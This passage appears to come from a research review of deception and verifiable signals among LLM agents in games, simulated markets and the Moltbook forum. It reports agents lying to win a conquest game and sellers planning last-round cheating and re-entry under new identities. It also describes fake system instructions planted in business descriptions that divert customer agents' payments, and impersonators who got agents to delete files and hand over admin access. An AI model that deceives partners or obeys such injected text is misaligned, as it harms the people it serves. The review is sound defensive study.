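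The program gained nothing by lying, because a hare hunter earns 3 in this game whatever the others do. Its false announcements hurt the listeners, which made it more a saboteur than an exploiter. If it had hunted stag as it announced, it would have earned 10 whenever the others did too.

El Mir and colleagues also tested a program that always announced "stag" but hunted it only half the time. It averaged 2.64 per round, and its partners averaged 2.37. The paper calls this an 11% premium for the liar, but the margins of error overlap widely. The liar would have earned more, 3 per round, by always hunting hare. Its average payoff implies that all three partners joined its stag hunts only about 23% of the time, below the 30% needed to make hunting stag worthwhile.

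The study cannot show directly whether the honest agents would have been better off without the channel, because no condition combined a liar with silence. In the conditions labelled "silent", the agents could still send messages, but the experimenters hid some of them without telling the agents. If the honest agents had ignored all messages and hunted hare, each would have earned 3 per round, compared with the average of about 1.5 they earned with the lying program.

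In one variant, which allows a rough comparison with a weaker channel, a central agent saw every message, while the other three saw only the central agent's message and knew the rest were hidden. When the group included a lying program, this restriction raised the honest agents' average payoff from 1.5 to between 2.2 and 2.6, because they trusted less and hunted stag less often. But when nobody lied, it cut the average payoff from 7.6 to 2.3.

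Restricting the channel lowers an agent's score by about 5.3 points per round in an honest group and raises it by about 0.9 in a group with a liar. These figures suggest that the full channel is better on average unless more than about 85% of groups contain a liar. This estimate is rough, partly because the restricted prompt also included a question about whether it was safe to cooperate, which probably made agents more cautious.

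### When the others can vote a liar out

In the video game Among Us, most players are crewmates who try to finish tasks, and a few are secret impostors who try to kill the crewmates. Unlike the agents in the orchard, the players can meet to discuss whom they suspect and vote to eject someone. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of a text version with agents based on Llama 3.2.

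The impostors won more often than the crewmates. Crews were more likely to win if they ejected more players, but not if they talked more. The discussions seem to have contained little evidence for identifying an impostor, and without such evidence the power to eject one is of little use. More than 99% of the crewmates' statements were suggestions or instructions, such as a proposal to check a certain room, and only 0.5% reported a fact or belief.

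Milkowski and Weninger used another language model to classify deceptive statements. It labelled 91.2% of them as equivocation, meaning vague or evasive language, and only 2.2% as outright falsehoods. No type of deception reliably predicted which side won. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections, which the researchers interpret as a response to suspicion. But games with more ejections also tend to have more meetings, and so more statements of every kind.

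These results are weak evidence that deception does not help the deceiver. Llama 3.2 is an old model, and its vague statements may come from poor writing as much as from an attempt to mislead. Every game also included meetings, so the study cannot show whether impostors would have won less often if nobody could talk.

Deception did seem to help the deceiver in a more recent experiment with stronger models. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a conquest game similar to Risk, in which four players negotiate in private and only one can win. The agents ran on several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Agents with ordinary instructions won 22.2% of their games. When the researchers encouraged one agent to deceive the others where necessary, the share of its negotiations that included a deceptive message rose from 21% to 83%, and it won 32.7% of its games.

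Agents could also improve without lying. An agent told to bargain harder won 30.9% of its games, as did one told to seek more military support from opponents. The ordinary agents accepted most offers without countering, so they may have been easy to exploit in several ways. An agent that could not negotiate, while its opponents could, won only 12.3% of its games.

Players in this game can refuse to deal with an opponent that has betrayed them, but this may not have protected them much. Each player sees only its own actions and those that target it, and negotiations are private. A player that breaks a promise to one opponent can therefore make the same promise to another that doesn't know about the betrayal.

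## Signals that can be checked, in experiments and in agent markets

Software can copy any text very easily, so an agent that has seen how cooperators write can reproduce their greetings, principles and promises word for word. A signal can keep such a mimic out only if it relies on something harder to copy, such as money the mimic would lose, a secret key, a long record of dealings or a program that others can inspect.

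### An entry fee and a bond

Suppose a group charges each new member a fee of 5. A cooperator earns 2 in each of ten rounds, so it nets 20 − 5 = 15. A mimic gains 4 by cheating once, after which the group excludes it, so it nets 4 − 5 = −1 and would do better not to join. The group only has to collect the fee and notice cheating after it happens, without judging anyone's character.

The fee fails if a mimic can return under a new name without paying again. The mimic's second theft brings its total to 8 − 5 = 3, and each further name adds 4. Charging for every new name solves this, but it also turns away honest agents with little business to do. A cooperator that expects to stay for only two rounds would earn 4 and pay 5.

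The fee also fails to deter mimics when a theft is worth enough. If one theft is worth 12, the mimic keeps 7 after paying the fee of 5. The group could raise the fee to 13 and still leave a ten-round cooperator with 7, but a fee high enough to deter a theft worth more than 20 would drive away the cooperators too. The fee also doesn't deter members that cheat late. A mimic that cooperates for nine rounds and cheats in the tenth earns 18 + 4 − 5 = 17, which is 2 more than an honest member earns.

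A refundable bond deters late cheating better than a fee does. If the group holds a deposit of 5 and returns it after the tenth round to members that never cheated, a member that cheats in the last round gains 2 but loses 5. Honest members give up only the temporary use of their money, so the group can ask for a much larger deposit than it could charge as a fee. But somebody has to decide who cheated. If the group catches only a third of cheats, they lose an average of 1.67 each, which is less than the 2 they gain, so late cheating is profitable again.

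Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested bonds in a simulated market where all the buyers and sellers ran on GPT-4o. Sellers knew whether a product was good or poor, and buyers found out only after paying. A seller earned 4 by selling a good product honestly and 6 by passing off a poor one as good, which left the buyer 4 worse off. In one version, buyers could see only a seller's past ratings. In the other, sellers could also attach a warrant to a product by depositing 8. A buyer could then pay 1 to challenge the seller's claim about the product's quality, and received the deposit if the claim was false.

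A liar that lost a challenge ended up with 6 − 8 = −2. If the chance of a successful challenge is *c*, lying about a warranted product earns 6 − 8*c* on average, which is less than the 4 earned by honesty when *c* is above one in four. The table shows averages over five runs.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of falsely described products | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
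| Sellers' total profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | 776 | 1,485 |

False sales fell from about 13% of all sales to 3%, and buyers and sellers both earned more. These totals don't show how honest sellers fared compared with dishonest ones. However, Lei and colleagues report that warrants raised honest sellers' profits in an earlier experiment by Swapneel Mehta and co-workers, in which language-model sellers faced human buyers.

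The researchers also asked sellers in the ratings-only market about their plans. Every seller planned to cheat near the end, when bad ratings could no longer hurt it, and in about 63% of the answers the seller intended to return under a new identity. The way the researchers asked may have suggested some of these plans, but the plans match the weaknesses of the entry fee.

When the researchers told sellers that they were in a price war, warrants only reduced average false sales from 9.8 to 8.0, but under two other kinds of financial pressure warrants almost eliminated them. Sellers in these tests could also message one another, which may have changed their behaviour too, since even without warrants they made far fewer false sales than the 45.8 in the table. The simulation also made challenges more useful to buyers by having them always reveal the truth.

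### What other checks can prove

Bonds and exclusion both require the group to recognise an agent when it returns, and digital signatures can help with this. The agent signs its messages with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a holder of the secret key wrote them and that nobody has altered them since. Others can then link a record of past behaviour to the key.

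Verifying an agent's identity does not establish its intentions. *AI Identity* (2026) describes an agent that an attacker has taken over. Its credentials remain valid and pass every cryptographic check, but it now follows the attacker's instructions instead of its owner's. A valid credential also does not show that only one agent is using it. An owner can run hundreds of copies at once under one identity, and these could inflate a reputation or swing a vote.

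Proof of identity can do harm if agents mistake it for a reason to trust. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, had one agent share out work among four others, one of which had a harmful goal. When they added proof that the displayed identities were genuine, average harm rose in all three software setups, though only trivially in one. They attribute this to the proof making the identity labels more credible without showing whether the advice was good. They tested only one coordinating model, so others may respond differently.

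An audit gives more direct evidence of how an agent will behave. A third party tests the agent and signs a certificate with the results. But the same model can act differently under other instructions or after a different conversation, so *AI Identity* considers any one-time assessment incomplete. An exploiter could also behave well until it had its certificate. Auditors could look at real transactions instead, but a clean record of small deals is weak evidence of what an agent will do when it could gain much more.

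Trusted hardware can show which program is running. A sealed area of a processor, called an enclave, signs a statement that identifies the program inside it. If a credential works only from one enclave, copies running elsewhere can't use it. The statement doesn't show what the program will do with the inputs it receives, and everyone has to trust the maker of the chip.

With a mediator, agents may not need to know each other's intentions. The kind of mediator that Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz analysed in 2009 plays on behalf of any agent that asks it to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect if only one does. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, your payoff depends on both players' choices as follows.

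| What your partner does | You delegate | You defect yourself | You cooperate yourself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Defects itself | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperates itself | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Delegating never earns less than defecting, whatever the partner does, so even an exploiter has no reason to refuse. Cooperators therefore don't have to use messages to identify exploiters. But they have to trust the mediator, which needs the power to act for them and must not take bribes. They also need to be sure that neither player can make a further move without the mediator's knowledge.

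Agents might also manage without a mediator if each could read the other's program. Tennenholtz showed how in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a program that receives the other's source code and then chooses an action. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each earns 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and earns at most 1, so neither gains by switching. The players can therefore cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which no exchange of promises could achieve.

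This program would defect against an equally cooperative program that contained one extra space. Agents built on language models are harder to check, because their behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings and on their current instructions, and reading these does not reveal what an agent will do. A partner also needs assurance that the code it sees is the code that will run, which trusted hardware might provide.

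These tools overlap with those Dafoe and colleagues listed in 2020. They work best in combination, because exclusion fails if an agent can return under a new identity, and a bond needs a judge to decide when it is forfeited.

### Telling agents how similar they are

Two agents that can't compare their programs might still learn how similar they are. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models that they would play a single Prisoner's Dilemma against an agent with a given similarity to themselves, scored from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. At first, the researchers did not tell the models what the score was based on. They collected ten decisions from each model at each level.

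When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected practically every time. When it included a similarity score, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, seven times out of ten, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores. GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine models, mixed the two actions at every level.

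A selfish agent may have a reason to respond to such a score. Suppose your partner makes the same choice as you with probability *s* and otherwise defects. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating earns 3*s* on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better if *s* is above one third. If a partner who doesn't match you instead makes the opposite choice, defecting earns *s* + 5(1 − *s*) on average, and cooperating is better only if *s* is above about 71%. Models that treated the score as a probability mostly assumed that a partner who didn't match them would defect, though in a few of their explanations they assumed the partner would make the opposite choice.

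Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theory treats your own choice as evidence of what a similar partner will choose. Causal decision theory considers only what your choice causes, and because your choice has no effect on your partner's, it recommends defecting whatever the score. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason causally. Overall, the models often cited self-interest in their explanations and rarely mentioned joint welfare, so the scores seem to have worked mainly because models concluded that cooperating would benefit them.

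Some models cooperated less when the prompt described the same measure as a difference instead of a similarity, and cooperation was much harder to achieve with more than two players. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated even when the prompt said only that a score existed but was unavailable.

#### Scores based on nothing

That last result suggests that the models were not weighing the evidence behind the score. To test this, Kundu and colleagues told five of the models where the score supposedly came from. The ten sources included tests of moral judgement, personality and expert knowledge, as well as random die rolls and coin tosses. The source made little difference. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores from random sequences, which have no bearing on a partner's behaviour. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated those scores as noise, though they sometimes cooperated when the random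 score reached 100%. People can make a similar mistake. In a 2004 study the researchers cite, people were more helpful to strangers who seemed to share their birthday.

The researchers also calculated real similarity scores from the models' answers to four benchmarks. For comparison, they had each model read another's answers and reasoning and judge how similar the two models were. On three of the benchmarks, both methods gave high scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the models' answers often differed, but the models still judged themselves to be much alike.

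Overrating similarity raised average payoffs. When the models used their own judgements of similarity, they captured about 62% of the gain that full cooperation would have brought, compared with about 2% when they used measured scores from Humanity's Last Exam. But an average can hide unequal gains. A model that ignores the score and defects, as GPT-5.4 mini did in the first test, benefits from every partner that cooperates because of the score.

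In a rough comparison with earlier results for other arrangements, measured similarity on moral or personality questions did slightly better than mediation. The models' own judgements ranked anywhere from fourth to tied for first with binding contracts, depending on the benchmark and on what the models read. None of these tests included an agent that tried to fake its score.

If agents respond to a score without checking what it is based on, an exploiter can forge a high one and earn 5 points instead of 1 from each partner that believes it. If agents cooperated only when a score reliably predicted cooperation, the exploiter would have to behave cooperatively to earn a high one. Kundu and colleagues warn that fabricated scores could manipulate agents in real use. A genuine score can also mislead, because agreement on a benchmark justifies cooperation only if it predicts agreement in the game.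 A mimic could copy its partner's answers to moral dilemmas and then defect, and two agents could run on the same model while only one had instructions to cheat.

Models may also respond to cues that take even less effort to produce. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, found that a few friendly exchanges made GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 easier to persuade, even when the arguments stayed the same. The trust a model said it had in its partner was a poor predictor of its behaviour, and models that reported more trust sometimes acted less trustingly. An owner therefore can't find out whether an agent is too trusting just by asking it.

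### False claims in a simulated market

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a market in which customers' agents shopped for meals and building services. These agents had to ask businesses about prices and about features such as outdoor seating. When the businesses were honest, this exchange was useful. Agents based on leading models of the time left customers better off than a simple rule that picked the cheapest business with the right items but could not account for its other features.

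In another test, some businesses used their descriptions to claim awards they had not won, quote invented reviews or warn that eating elsewhere risked food poisoning. Some inserted fake system instructions to choose them. The results depended heavily on the customer's model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, although the strongest fake instructions had some effect on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, fake instructions often diverted every payment to the business that used them. Fake awards and reviews also won extra payments from the two small models.

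This supports the view that better reading protects honest agents, but it protected only customers whose agents could read claims well. Because the market offered no way to check an award, a model could resist fake ones only by discounting all such claims, so even a restaurant with a real award would have gained little by mentioning it. A signal that buyers could verify would have helped that restaurant without helping restaurants that lied.

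Verification would not have helped buyers that never compared offers. Every model chose the first proposal it received between 60% and 100% of the time, so replying quickly could matter more than being good or honest. The agents in the experiment also did not learn from earlier purchases, so a dishonest business had no reputation to lose.

### Impersonation and the record of Moltbook

There is little evidence about false credentials among agents in actual use. In a test described in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a person took the display name of an agent's owner in a separate channel. The agent believed the person was its owner and complied with requests to shut down its system, delete files and reassign administrator access. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) describes a slower failure, in which an assistant first says correctly that it cannot verify a user's claim to be its developer but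 later treats the claim as established. In both cases a person, not another agent, did the deceiving. The cases show that an agent can accept a claimed identity without proof, but not how often impersonators succeed in practice or how much they gain.

The largest public record of agents dealing with strangers comes from Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, describes how the site left its database open to anyone, including the login keys for 1.5 million agents. An outsider could have posted as any of them, even those with the best reputations. The site's operators closed the gap within hours of the first warning. Wiz also found that the site could not check whether an "agent" was an AI, and that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million accounts, an average of 88 each.

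Moltbook required agents to pass an automated test before posting, but 10a Labs (2026) reports in *When Agents Talk* that people could pass it by hand or with a language model's help. 10a Labs classified roughly a fifth of posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious, but cautioned that its method may have overcounted manipulative posts.

The timing of an account's posts is a weak signal of whether a person or an autonomous agent is behind it. Researchers with weeks of data have interpreted irregular timing in opposite ways. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reasoned that an agent running on its own would post at regular intervals, and that irregular timing suggested a person's involvement. By this measure, 15.3% of the accounts with enough posts to classify looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, found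 irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active persistent accounts, but took it as a sign of automation because these accounts acted in bursts faster than anyone could type. The two studies looked at different accounts, and Li left out comments, so both could be partly right.

Other signals on the site also carried little information. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their own profile. Votes hardly reflected what a post contained, 97.3% of comments received no upvotes, and the account with the highest reputation score had written only four posts. The researchers trace much of this to the instructions that agents downloaded from the site, which included commenting in the agents' regular checklist but at first left out voting. The reputation system therefore failed largely because agents rarely voted, and exploiters didn't have to corrupt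 it.

Agents also had few lasting relationships in which a lie might have consequences. Only 3.3% of interactions between pairs of accounts went both ways, compared with 22% to 60% on human networks. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found a rate of 4.1% in the first days, and reported that adversarial posts drew six times as much engagement as normal ones. This doesn't show that the adversarial posts succeeded, because a reply to a scam may be a warning. None of these studies measured what deceptive accounts earned or what honest ones lost, and Moltbook had no comparable version without messages, so its record can't show which side gained more from signalling.

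Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. According to The Decoder, Meta executive Vishal Shah valued it as "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners." Such a registry could help hold owners responsible for what their agents do. In the entry-fee example, an owner that paid 5 once and ran 88 agents, each of which cheated once for 4, would make 352 − 5 = 347. If the group excluded the owner after the first theft, the owner would lose 1, unless all 88 agents cheated at once. Charging the fee for every agent would also deter simultaneous cheating, but only if the registry could tell 88 agents from one agent running as 88 copies.
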